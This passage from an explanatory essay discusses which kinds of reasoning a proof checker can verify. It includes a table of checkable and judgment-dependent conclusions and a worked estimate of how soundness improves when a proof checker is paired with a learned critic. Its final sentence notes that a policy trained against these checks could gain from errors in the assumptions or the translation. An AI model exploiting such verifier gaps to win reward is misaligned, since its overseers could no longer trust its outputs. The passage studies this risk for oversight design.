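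Formal proof also can't stop people from misreading a correct result. After PSI's announcement, a computer scientist told 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out one kind of speedup, which its authors had already conjectured didn't exist, and doesn't affect Shor's factoring algorithm.

### Which reasoning can be formalized

In principle, a computer can check any argument that proceeds by exact rules from stated assumptions. That covers pure mathematics and much of the work of proving that a program meets its specification. In practice, someone first has to define the relevant concepts in a formal language, which can take a lot of work in fields where few people have used it. A program can check only parts of most other reasoning.

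| Conclusion | What a program can check | What remains to be judged |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem is true | Every inference | Whether the formal statement matches the intended one |
| A program is safe to use | That the code meets a specification | Whether the specification covers what could go wrong |
| A bridge will hold | The calculations | Whether the model of the load and materials is realistic |
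| A drug works | The statistics | Whether the trial was sound and other explanations fail |
| A research plan is promising | Very little | Nearly everything |

Where exact steps can be separated from the rest, a developer could send them to a proof checker and keep a learned critic for the others. In the earlier example, 100 independent steps at 99% each gave a 37% chance of a sound argument. Suppose 95 of those steps are mathematical and 5 are assumptions about the world. Once a proof checker has confirmed the 95 steps, the chance rises to 95%. But the critic probably judges the assumptions worst. If it can give each of them only a 90% chance of being right, the argument has a 59% chance of being sound even with flawless mathematics. A policy that trains against the checker and critic together can gain from errors only in the assumptions or in the translation.
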